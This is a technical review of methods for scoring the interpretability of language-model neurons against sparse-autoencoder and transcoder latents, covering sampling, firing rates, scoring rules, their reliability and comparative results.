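| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
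| Sampled from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Explanations based on top examples were more specific and better at rejecting non-activating text, but they missed more of the weaker activations. For example, the explainer described one latent from its top examples as responding to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole activation range showed that it also responded to "buff" and "Buffy". The broader explanation scored 0.93 on detection, and the narrower one scored 0.74.

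Sampling from the whole range can also produce an explanation that is too broad. The top examples of another latent were clearly about food, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89. Given random examples instead, the explainer wrote a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

Scoring the explanations on top examples alone would have hidden the drawback of top-only sampling. The average differences are small, but again this experiment included only latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder latents by testing how well a judge can tell one unit's examples from others. Neurons scored about as well as latents on top examples but clearly worse on examples from across the range, so the choice of sampling can determine whether a study finds a gap.

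Newer work often samples by activation strength. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for diagnosing bad explanations that uses 20 examples per latent, five from each quarter of the activation range. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) instead draws all four activating examples in each intruder test from a single decile and averages over deciles. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the bottom.

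Drawing from one decile at a time can miss that a unit has two unrelated meanings. If a unit responds strongly to ferries and weakly to court verdicts, and each decile contains only one of these topics, the unit could get a perfect score in every decile. Paulo and Belrose ran a second test that can detect this, in which all five examples activated the same latent but one came from a different decile. With four examples from the top decile and one from the bottom, the judge found the odd one out 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. So a latent's strongest examples don't fully represent its weakest ones.

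*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of vision models, suggests that top inputs describe latents better than they describe ordinary neurons, because latents are more monosemantic. If so, showing only the top inputs hides more of what neurons do than of what latents do. The paper proposes using importance sampling to show human raters the most informative inputs. Importance sampling chooses some examples more often and then gives them less weight in the average, so raters still see strong activations but the result describes the whole range.

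### Held-out examples and near-duplicates

If the judge scores an explanation on the same examples the explainer saw, a list of those examples would score well. Researchers therefore keep some examples for scoring only. In one experiment, Paulo and colleagues collected 40 prompts per latent and gave 10 to the explainer and 30 to the scorer. The split should be random within each band of activation strength. If the explainer gets the 20 strongest examples and the scorer gets the next 20, an explanation may fail partly because the scorer's examples activate the unit less strongly.

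Holding examples back for scoring also raises the number of times a latent must fire. Giving an explainer 40 examples and a scorer 100 others takes 140 separate excerpts. Neurons almost always have that many, but a latent that fires 200 times may not, because it can fire on several tokens in a row. If it always fires in runs of three, 200 active tokens give only about 67 separate excerpts.

Near-duplicates make too few examples look like enough. A model computes the same activations each time it reads the same text, so copies of a passage sit next to each other in a unit's ranking. If a website repeats one licence notice on thousands of pages and the notice activates a neuron strongly, all 20 top examples could be that notice. The judge would then find a perfect pattern in what is effectively one example.

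Removing all but one copy fixes this, although a latent that responds only to that notice then has just one example and has to be left out of the comparison. Researchers also need to look for sentences that recur across different units. In BERT, the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates. The interpretability illusion remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers, so the outliers weren't its only cause. But they make the lists for different units less independent than they look.

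### How much of a unit 20 examples show

The firing rate is the share of tokens on which a unit's activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Imagine a corpus of 10 million tokens and 20 examples per unit, each containing one active token. A latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens has 100 active tokens in the corpus, so 20 examples show 20% of its activity. A neuron that fires on 20% of tokens has 2 million, so 20 examples show 0.001%. (A 32-token excerpt would contain about six of the neuron's active tokens, but that still brings the total to only 0.006%.)

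With top-only sampling, the judge sees the strongest fifth of the latent's activity but only the strongest hundred-thousandth of the neuron's. Counting tokens exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the strongest activations matter most. Suppose that each unit's activations, on the tokens where it fires, follow an exponential distribution. The top fraction $p$ of its active tokens then accounts for a share

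$$p\left(1 + \ln \tfrac{1}{p}\right)$$

of its total activation. For the latent, $p$ is 0.2 and the share is 52%. For the neuron, $p$ is 0.00001 and the share is about 0.0125%. The judge sees half of what the latent does and almost nothing of what the neuron does.

This usually favours the neuron. If its strongest activations share one topic and its ordinary ones cover many, top-only sampling shows only that topic, which fits what Shabalin and Piotrowski found. Outliers can work against the neuron, since the top 20 of 2 million tokens are more likely to be oddities than the top 20 of 100.

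Enlarging the corpus also changes the test. In a billion tokens, the same latent is active on 10,000, so its top 20 are the strongest 0.2% instead of the strongest 20%. Two studies that both report "the top 20 examples" may therefore have tested quite different parts of the same latent's activation range.

Stratified sampling, which takes equal numbers of examples from each band of activation strength, mostly solves the coverage problem. A random sample of 20 describes a large population almost as well as a small one, which is why an opinion poll doesn't need many more people in a large country than in a small one. If a tenth of each unit's activity has a second meaning, a random sample of 20 misses it 12% of the time for the neuron and 10% of the time for the latent. Coverage of 0.001% is a serious problem only when the examples all come from one end of the range.

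But stratified sampling introduces a bias against neurons. An SAE's encoder sets weak matches to zero, so they never enter a latent's ranking. A neuron has no such cut-off, and many of its 2 million active tokens may be barely above the researchers' threshold. Under the exponential assumption, the weaker half of the active tokens accounts for only 15% of the total activation but supplies half of the judge's examples. If those weak activations are mostly noise that later layers barely respond to, they lower the neuron's score unfairly. Raising the threshold would help, but there is no obvious value to choose.

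Firing rate also limits the choice of *non-activating* examples. If a neuron fires on 20% of tokens, each independently of the others, only about 0.08% of 32-token excerpts contain no active token. For the rare latent, over 99.9% contain none. EleutherAI, a research group, describes testing each latent with twenty random non-activating examples. These are easy to find, but possibly too easy to tell apart from activating ones. Paulo and colleagues point out that random text seldom contains the word a latent fires on most. A judge can therefore succeed without knowing whether the latent fires on every use of that word or only in certain contexts.

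### Firing rates in recent models

The average firing rate of a set of latents is the number active per token divided by the size of the dictionary. The first five rows of the table use figures from Shabalin and Piotrowski for transcoders about two-thirds of the way through each model, and the next two use figures from Paulo and colleagues for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The last row is for neurons. It counts only the 64 most active at each token as firing, and treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units.

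| Units | Number in the layer | Active per token | Average firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents, Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 47 | 1 in 5,600 tokens |
| Transcoder latents, Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 41 | 1 in 6,400 |
| Transcoder latents, Qwen 3 8B | 164,000 | 44 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Transcoder latents, Llama 3.1 8B, large | 131,000 | 53 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Transcoder latents, Llama 3.1 8B, small | 32,000 | 52 | 1 in 630 |
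| SAE latents, Gemma 2 9B, large | 131,000 | 34 | 1 in 3,900 |
| SAE latents, Gemma 2 9B, small | 16,000 | 36 | 1 in 460 |
| Neurons, Gemma 3 4B, top 64 | 20,480 | 64 | 1 in 320 |

So the latent in the example above, which fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens, is rarer than average, but a dictionary contains many like it because a few frequent latents account for much of the activity. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, the 9% of latents that closely match individual neurons produce 64% of all activations, so each fires on roughly 1 in 780 tokens on average, compared with about 1 in 8,900 for each of the other latents that fire at all.

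Neurons have no single comparable firing rate, because they are rarely exactly zero and the rate depends on the threshold. In rough measurements on Gemma 2 2B, neurons exceeded a threshold on about 10% to 25% of tokens, so 20% is a realistic figure for the calculation. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of many separate feed-forward blocks (experts), which caps the average rate at a lower level. Gemma 4 26B-A4B sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, so a neuron in one of them can fire on at most about 6% of tokens on average, whatever the threshold.

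### Making the rates more alike

One remedy is to sparsify the neurons by keeping only the $k$ most active in a layer at each token and setting the rest to zero. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a selection for analysis, so the model can still run with all its neurons. Paulo and colleagues tried $k = 32$ and $k = 256$, which give average firing rates of 0.22% and 1.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. Sparsifying raised the neurons' scores, but they still scored lower than latents.

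Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend a $k$ of around 64 and counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which suits gated neurons.

Sparsifying changes what the researchers are testing. A neuron's activation now depends on the other neurons, because the same value can be in the top 64 at one token and outside it at another. Neurons whose activations are naturally small may rarely reach the top 64, so neurons can now be missing too. In Gemma 3 4B, the remaining neurons also reconstructed the block's output poorly, with an error larger than the variance of the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to train a linear correction before these neurons could replace the block well.

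The quantity to match is how often each unit fires, rather than how many units are active per token. Keeping 47 neurons per token in Gemma 3 4B gives the same number of active units as the transcoder, but the average neuron still fires 13 times as often as the average latent because there are far fewer neurons than latents. Matching the average firing rate would mean keeping about four neurons per token.

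A second remedy gives each unit its own threshold. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used this method on image networks. For each unit $k$, they chose the threshold $T_k$ that satisfies

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005,$$

where $a_k$ is the unit's activation at any position in any image. Every unit then counts as active at exactly 0.5% of positions, regardless of its scale, and researchers can compare units without deciding how large an activation is large.

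For the neuron that fires on 20% of tokens, a 0.5% threshold keeps 50,000 of its 2 million active tokens, or the strongest 2.5%. The same threshold can't work for the latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens, because 99.999% of its activations are zero. To give both units the same rate, researchers would have to lower the quantile to 0.001%, which leaves the neuron with its strongest 100 tokens. The test would then compare all of the latent's nonzero activations with only the neuron's most extreme ones.

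The quantile can also change what a unit seems to mean. A longer paper on the same method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), describes two units that respond to paintings and to horses. With a looser threshold, both also respond to the colour brown. Thresholds tighter than 0.5% missed some objects altogether. A fixed quantile makes the comparison consistent, but researchers still have to choose it and should report results for more than one.

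Researchers can also pair each neuron with a latent that fires about as often, without altering the activations. This tests both units over their usual range, but latents that fire as often as neurons aren't typical. In Gemma 3 4B, the frequent latents are largely the ones that match individual neurons, so researchers could be comparing neurons with near-copies of themselves. A small gap in interpretability between these pairs would reveal little about the rest of the dictionary.

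Matching units by firing rate would also discard the rare, specific latents that are a main reason for training a dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that, for 75.6% of them, the transcoder latent that best detected the phrase fired on it in the latent's top-activating text. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. Restricting the comparison to frequent units would exclude most of these latents, so a study that matches by rate should also report the unmatched result.

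Attention heads limit the options further. GPT-2 small has only 12 heads per layer, so keeping just the most active one at each token still gives an average firing rate of 8%. Hardly any latents fire that often, so matching by rate fails too. A per-unit quantile works because a head's output norm varies continuously from token to token, but the result depends on what the researchers chose to measure as the head's activation.

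## Scoring the sentences the same way for every unit

Once each unit has its sentences, a person or a language model acts as the judge and uses them to score the unit. Researchers mostly use one of five scoring rules. In four of them, an explainer first writes a short explanation of the unit, such as "mentions of ferries", and the judge tests that explanation. The fifth, the intruder test, doesn't require a written explanation.

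| Rule | Input to the judge | Judge's answer | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | explanation and a text | predicted activation at every token | correlation with the true activations | 0 |
| Detection | explanation and several excerpts | yes or no for each excerpt | share correct | 0.5 if half the excerpts are activating |
| Fuzzing | explanation and excerpts with marked tokens | yes or no for each marking | share correct | 0.5 if half the markings are right |
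| Rubric | explanation and an excerpt | a rating, for example from 1 to 4 | average rating | no fixed value |
| Intruder test | five excerpts and no explanation | the excerpt that doesn't belong | share correct | 0.2 |

Even if researchers use the same wording of any of these rules for neurons and latents, the test can be harder for one kind of unit than for the other.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

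Bills and colleagues introduced simulation to test GPT-4's explanations of neurons. The judge reads the explanation and a text, then predicts the unit's activation at every token. If $a_t$ is the true activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the prediction and bars denote averages over the scored tokens, the score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

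A perfect prediction scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the unit score 0 on average. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by a positive constant leaves $r$ unchanged, so neurons and latents don't need a common scale.

Researchers usually compute the correlation on a mix of top-activating and random text. Paulo and colleagues point out that this gives the strongest activations too much weight, but simulation is too expensive to run on hundreds of examples per unit. They estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge: about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing, $3,600 for the cheaper method of simulation, and $18,700 for simulation in which the judge predicts one token at a time.

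They also argue that a yes-or-no prediction is enough for a latent. A latent is zero at almost every token, so predicting whether it is active captures most of its variation. The argument is weaker for neurons, because a yes-or-no label discards the differences between activations that fall on the same side of the researchers' chosen threshold.

In detection, the judge reads the explanation and five shuffled excerpts, and decides for each excerpt whether it activates the unit. Nothing in the excerpts shows which token matters. With $M$ excerpts, true labels $y_m$ and answers $\hat y_m$, the score is

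$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_m = y_m],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some studies use the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the probability that the judge ranks a random activating excerpt above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the proportion of activating excerpts.

Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. Researchers mark the active tokens in some excerpts and the wrong tokens in others, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. This makes the test stricter for units with many active tokens. If a judge accepts each correctly marked token 95% of the time, independently of the others, it accepts an excerpt with six correct marks only 74% of the time. A neuron that fires on 20% of tokens has about six active tokens in a 32-token excerpt, whereas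 a latent may have just one.

### One unit in two tests

A latent might fire on the name of a vehicle when the text reports a delay or a cancellation. The explainer writes "reports of delayed or cancelled journeys", which describes the passages well but doesn't identify the active word. The table shows a detection test with six excerpts. The active token is in italics, which the judge doesn't see.

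| Excerpt | Latent active? | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The morning *ferry* was cancelled after the storm | yes | yes |
| Our *train* arrived forty minutes late | yes | yes |
| Fog delayed every *flight* into Oslo | yes | yes |
| She paints ferries and harbours in oils | no | no |
| The court cancelled Monday's hearing | no | no |
| The council delayed its vote on bus lanes | no | yes |

The judge gets five out of six right, for a detection score of 0.83.

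For fuzzing, the researchers mark "ferry", "train" and "flight" in the three activating excerpts, and the judge accepts all of them. They then mark a wrong word in each of the same excerpts, choosing "cancelled", "late" and "Oslo". The explanation fits "cancelled" and "late" at least as well as it fits the vehicles, so the judge wrongly accepts them and rejects only "Oslo". The judge gets four out of six right, a score of 0.67. But if the researchers put the wrong marks in the non-activating excerpts, on "oils", "hearing" and "lanes", the judge rejects all three and the same explanation scores 1.

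Paulo and colleagues found similar disagreements in real latents. An explanation about URLs with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Simulation required the judge to predict which parts of each link were active, whereas for fuzzing it mostly had to tell marked links from other marked text. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the judge recognised the right kind of word (such as "is"). It scored 0.43 on detection because it was too vague about the passages in which the latent fires.

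Across 800 explanations, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores. The correlation between simulation and detection scores was only 0.44. A comparison of neurons with latents could therefore give different results under detection than under simulation, so researchers should use at least two scoring rules, as Paulo and colleagues recommend.

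### Do the scores agree with people?

In rubric scoring, the judge reads an explanation next to an excerpt and rates how well they match, instead of making a prediction. Paulo and colleagues had people do this on a four-point scale, from an explanation unrelated to the text (1) to one that describes the activation of the tokens (4). A language model can also apply a rubric, as in Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. A rubric has no fixed chance level, because a lenient rater may give an irrelevant explanation a 2. Researchers can estimate a chance level by shuffling the explanations between units and rating the mismatched pairs.

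The human ratings covered 81 explanations and 700 excerpts, with at least five excerpts per latent. Paulo and colleagues used the Spearman correlation to compare the latents' average ratings with their automated scores. This correlation is 1 when both measures rank the latents in the same order.

| Automated rule | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
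| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the activating text. The order of the top three is uncertain. With 81 explanations, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.72, which includes fuzzing's 0.69. The rubric may also explain part of fuzzing's lead, because explanations had to match the active tokens to get a top rating. All 81 explanations were for latents, so the study doesn't show whether the automated scores are equally accurate for neurons.

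Collecting more human ratings is difficult. *Beyond Top Activations* describes existing crowdsourced evaluations as noisy and costly, and says they typically cover only the highest-activating inputs.

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs using pairs of contrasting stories, without a language-model judge. It reports a Spearman correlation of over 0.70 with results from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both measures are automated.

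### Finding the intruder

If an explanation scores badly, the unit may be hard to understand, or the explainer may have done a poor job. Paulo and Belrose designed the intruder test to remove that ambiguity. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and use it to tell activating examples from non-activating ones, even if that meaning can't be put briefly into words.

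They tested latents from four SAEs, each trained on the output of a different feed-forward block in SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. The four activating excerpts in each test come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. The fifth excerpt, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Every excerpt is 32 tokens long. In the activating excerpts, the active tokens are marked for the judge. In the intruder, random tokens are marked, as many as the other excerpts have on average, so the judge can't identify it by a lack of marks.

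Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents, answering around 10 to 20 prompts for each. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the highest tenth of the range. A third of the latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, close to the 20% that guessing would give.

The language-model judges ranked the latents much as the humans did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The humans mostly scored higher than Claude, which suggests the model wasn't succeeding by using patterns too complicated for a person to see. On another set of 40 latents, two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87, although each score came from only three to five prompts. The raters knew the purpose of the test and had experience with latents, so people without that background might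 do worse.

The choice of judge can still affect the comparison. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time. With a judge this weak, neurons and latents would both score near chance, which could hide a real difference between them. The judges in this study were models from 2024 and early 2025. A stronger judge could find patterns they missed, and if those patterns are more common in one kind of unit, the gap between neurons and latents, for example, would change.

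Over the 56 latents, human accuracy on the intruder test correlated moderately with the explanation-based scores (0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection). A variant that needs much less compute, using a small embedding model to check whether activating excerpts resemble one another, reached 0.48. It compares whole passages and probably doesn't use the marks.

The intruder test is useful for comparing different kinds of unit because its chance level is 20% for every unit, however often the unit fires. But the intruder must be an excerpt that doesn't activate the unit. For a neuron that fires on 20% of tokens, hardly any 32-token excerpts qualify, and the few that do are likely to be unusual text, such as a row of digits. A judge could pick them out as odd without understanding the neuron, which would inflate the neuron's score. Raising the threshold at which a unit counts as active makes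 ordinary intruders easier to find.

### Would the same unit get the same score again?

Agreement with people is one requirement for a score, and repeatability is another. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 latents per experiment. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient,

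$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of one latent. A value near 1 means that repeated scoring separates the latents in the same way each time. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores agree less than chance would predict. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

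| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

They conclude that detection is the most stable rule overall and that researchers shouldn't rely on fuzzing alone. This conflicts with the human ratings, where fuzzing did best. Corpus size may explain some of the conflict. Each corpus in this study had 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, compared with 10 million for Paulo and colleagues, so there were far fewer examples to choose from for each latent. Fuzzing was also the most repeatable rule when only the sampled examples changed, though its values were still poor.

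Averages can still be compared when the ICC is low. Suppose the true scores of latents have a standard deviation of 0.05 and each measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The ICC is only 0.2 because the latents differ so little relative to the noise, but the average of 200 latents has a standard error of about 0.008, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.05 between latents and neurons. With this much noise, however, the "ten most interpretable" neurons from one run can't be expected to come out on top in the next. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the draw of examples, the ten highest-scoring latents under simulation or detection overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

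Changing the corpus is a bigger problem because it can shift the average score. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora, while the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. A study that scored neurons on one corpus and latents on another could therefore find a gap of 0.14 in simulation score even if the units were equally interpretable.

### When the right answer is "none of them"

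The remaining problems come from firing rates, and SAEBench's interpretability test shows how large they can be. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of detection to score 1,000 latents per SAE, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge. For each latent, the judge sees 14 unmarked excerpts: 2 with the highest activations, 2 sampled with probability proportional to activation, and 10 chosen at random. The score is the share of excerpts the judge labels correctly.

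The SAEBench paper calls the random excerpts controls but doesn't specify what happens if one of them activates the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in more detail. By its account, each excerpt is a window of 21 tokens, and a window, random or not, counts as active if the latent's activation on any token in it exceeds 1% of the highest found for that latent.

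If a latent is active on 0.01% of tokens, the four selected windows are active and the ten random ones almost certainly aren't. A judge that always answers "none", without reading the windows, scores 10/14, or 0.71. If a unit exceeds 1% of its maximum almost everywhere, all 14 windows count as active, and the same judge scores close to 0.

Many units fall between these extremes. If a unit exceeds the threshold on a share $f$ of tokens, independently at each token, a random window is inactive with probability $(1-f)^{21}$. The table gives the expected score for three patterns of answers. The last column is for a judge that has a perfect explanation of the unit's strong activations and picks exactly the four selected windows.

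| Share of tokens above the threshold | Random windows that count as active | Answer "none" | Answer "all" | Pick the four selected windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 19% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 89% | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The score depends mainly on how often the unit fires. A neuron that fires on 20% of tokens scores 0.29 with an explanation that would give a sparse latent a perfect score. But if the explainer writes something as vague as "common English words", the judge may answer "all", and the neuron then scores 0.99.

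If we instead read SAEBench's paper as counting every random excerpt as inactive, answering "none" would score 0.71 for every unit, but most of the frequent neuron's labels would be wrong. The labelling problem also affects principal components, which Karvonen and colleagues treat as latents to provide a baseline in all their charts. Principal components are the directions along which a model's activations vary most, and nearly all of them are non-zero at every token. How their interpretability scores compare with the latents' therefore depends heavily on the labelling rule.

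Balanced accuracy fixes the problem of the "none" answer. It averages sensitivity (the share of active windows the judge gets right) and specificity (the share of inactive windows it gets right), so answering "none" scores 0.5 for every unit. But specificity is undefined for a unit with no inactive windows.

A more complete fix is to use the per-unit thresholds of network dissection. At the 0.5% setting, any unit that fires at least 0.5% of the time would be active in about one random window in ten.

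### Two explanations with the same accuracy

A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts avoids SAEBench's imbalance, but it hides a different effect of firing rate. Suppose two explanations each have 95% sensitivity and specificity, one for a latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens and the other for a neuron that fires on 20%. Both score 0.95 on a balanced test.

Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real. If $\pi$ is the firing rate, it is

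$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)} .$$

In a corpus of 10 million tokens, the latent is active on 1,000. Its explanation correctly predicts 950 of those activations but also predicts about 500,000 that don't happen, so its precision is 0.2%. The neuron's explanation predicts 1.9 million activations correctly and 400,000 wrongly, for a precision of 83%.

The latent's explanation would need a specificity of about 99.998% to match the neuron's precision, and no ordinary test could verify that. Even if a judge makes no mistakes on 100 random non-activating examples, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, which would limit the latent's precision to 0.3%.

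Reporting sensitivity, specificity and the firing rate separately would be better than reporting precision alone, because almost any explanation of a unit that rarely fires gets a low precision. Readers could then see that the latent's explanation picks out the right kind of text but is far from predicting when the latent fires.

Simulation has the same problem. If the unit and the prediction are both either on or off, with the same 95% figures, the correlation is 0.90 on a balanced sample, but on ordinary text it is about 0.86 for the neuron and 0.04 for the latent. Mixing in top-activating text raises the latent's score far more than the neuron's, so the proportion of such text in the sample can determine which unit scores higher.

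EleutherAI describes another test, in which a language model writes new passages from the explanation and the score is how many of them activate the unit. This test favors units that fire often. Almost any 32-token passage activates a neuron that fires on 20% of tokens, so even a meaningless explanation would get a nearly perfect score.

### Harder non-activating examples

Specificity also depends on which non-activating examples the judge sees. Suppose a latent fires on "ferry" only in timetables, but the explanation is "mentions of ferries", which is too broad. Random text rarely mentions ferries, so it rarely exposes this error, and the judge gets 99.9% of random non-activating examples right. With a sensitivity of 95%, balanced accuracy is 0.97. If the researchers replace half of those examples with passages that mention ferries outside timetables, the judge gets all of the new ones wrong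 and the score falls to about 0.72.

One way to find such examples is to use a latent's neighbours, the latents with similar decoder directions. Neighbours often respond to related text, so excerpts that activate one but not the other make difficult test cases. EleutherAI proposed testing against neighbours for this reason. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations failed to distinguish a latent from others close to it.

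Some kinds of unit have closer neighbours than others, however. A dictionary usually has far more latents than a layer has neurons, and many of those latents cover narrow parts of the same topic. Testing each unit against its nearest neighbour would therefore be harder for latents, and harder still with a larger dictionary.

It is fairer to choose each unit's non-activating excerpts by their text, picking those that share words with its activating excerpts or are closest to them in meaning. A neuron that responds to both ferries and verdicts would need near misses for each topic. Even then, harder examples are likely to lower latents' scores more than neurons', because random examples are especially easy to rule out for units that activate rarely and on specific content.

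### Why these rules suit heads less well

Every rule so far treats an activation as occurring at one token, but an attention head acts on a pair of tokens, the one it attends *from* and the one it attends *to*. In "Yesterday Anna said that Anna would drive", a name-copying head might attend from the second "Anna" to the first. If the researchers mark only the second "Anna", the head looks like a unit that responds to names, and the explanation "names" would pass a fuzzing test even though it omits that the name must be repeated.

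Marking both tokens solves that but makes the task larger. In a 32-token excerpt, a neuron can be active at 32 tokens, while a head can be active at 528 pairs of tokens (counting each token paired with itself), so a judge simulating the head would have to predict 528 numbers. In fuzzing, a marking can have the wrong "from" token, the wrong "to" token or both. If every incorrect marking has both wrong, a judge can reject it by checking only one token, so researchers need some markings with only one error.

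Short excerpts also put heads at a disadvantage, because they may contain only one of the two tokens that a head's attention connects. SAEBench's windows extend ten tokens either side of a central token, so they omit anything the head attends to more than ten tokens before it.

Some heads also do the same simple thing in every sentence. A head that always attends to the previous token is easy to describe in full, but it is always active, so detection has no non-activating excerpts. The intruder test also fails, because if researchers rank sentences by the size of the head's activation and call the weakest ones inactive, the judge can't tell them from the others and finds the intruder about 20% of the time. That score would usually be taken to mean that the head is uninterpretable.

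Fuzzing with pairs of tokens can handle this head. The researchers mark a token and the one before it in some excerpts, and a token and one from further back in others. A judge given the explanation "attends to the previous token" would classify every marking correctly. But the heads would then be scored on a different test from the neurons and latents, whose markings involve single tokens. A score of 0.8 on pairs needn't mean the same as 0.8 on single tokens, even though guessing scores 0.5 on both, because the judge has more to check and the researchers have more ways to create an incorrect marking.

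## Results for neurons against sparse-autoencoder latents

Neurons and latents both produce one number per token, so researchers can give them the same test without first defining an activation. Most such studies found latents easier to interpret, some by a wide margin. One of the most detailed studies found almost no difference when researchers kept only the strongest neurons at each token.

### The first comparisons

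The first two comparisons, both from 2023, favoured latents. Bricken and colleagues used the neurons of a one-layer model, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used simulation on a mix of top-activating and random text. The models were small, so it was unclear whether the result would hold in a commercial model.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) compared 100 randomly chosen SAE latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. In one test, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explained each unit and used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on held-out text. In the other, Opus rated how well an explanation matched text that activated the unit, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Latents scored significantly higher than neurons on both tests.

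The researchers also read examples for 50 latents and 50 neurons, and found that neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. They don't mention hiding which units were latents and which were neurons. They published the scores only as plots, which makes it hard to compare the size of the gap with later results. The rating test measures whether the concept is present when the unit is active, but not whether the unit is active whenever the concept is present, which a good explanation should also get right.

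The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so some latents could be copies of earlier neurons. The researchers checked a random subset of the about one million latents in their smallest SAE. For 82% of the latents they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most latents weren't copies of neurons.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

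Raw neurons are active on so much text that a short explanation can hardly cover it all. To make neurons easier to explain, Paulo and colleagues kept only the 32 or 256 most active in a layer at each token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged the explanations. The table gives median scores, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
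| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward latents | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
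| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |
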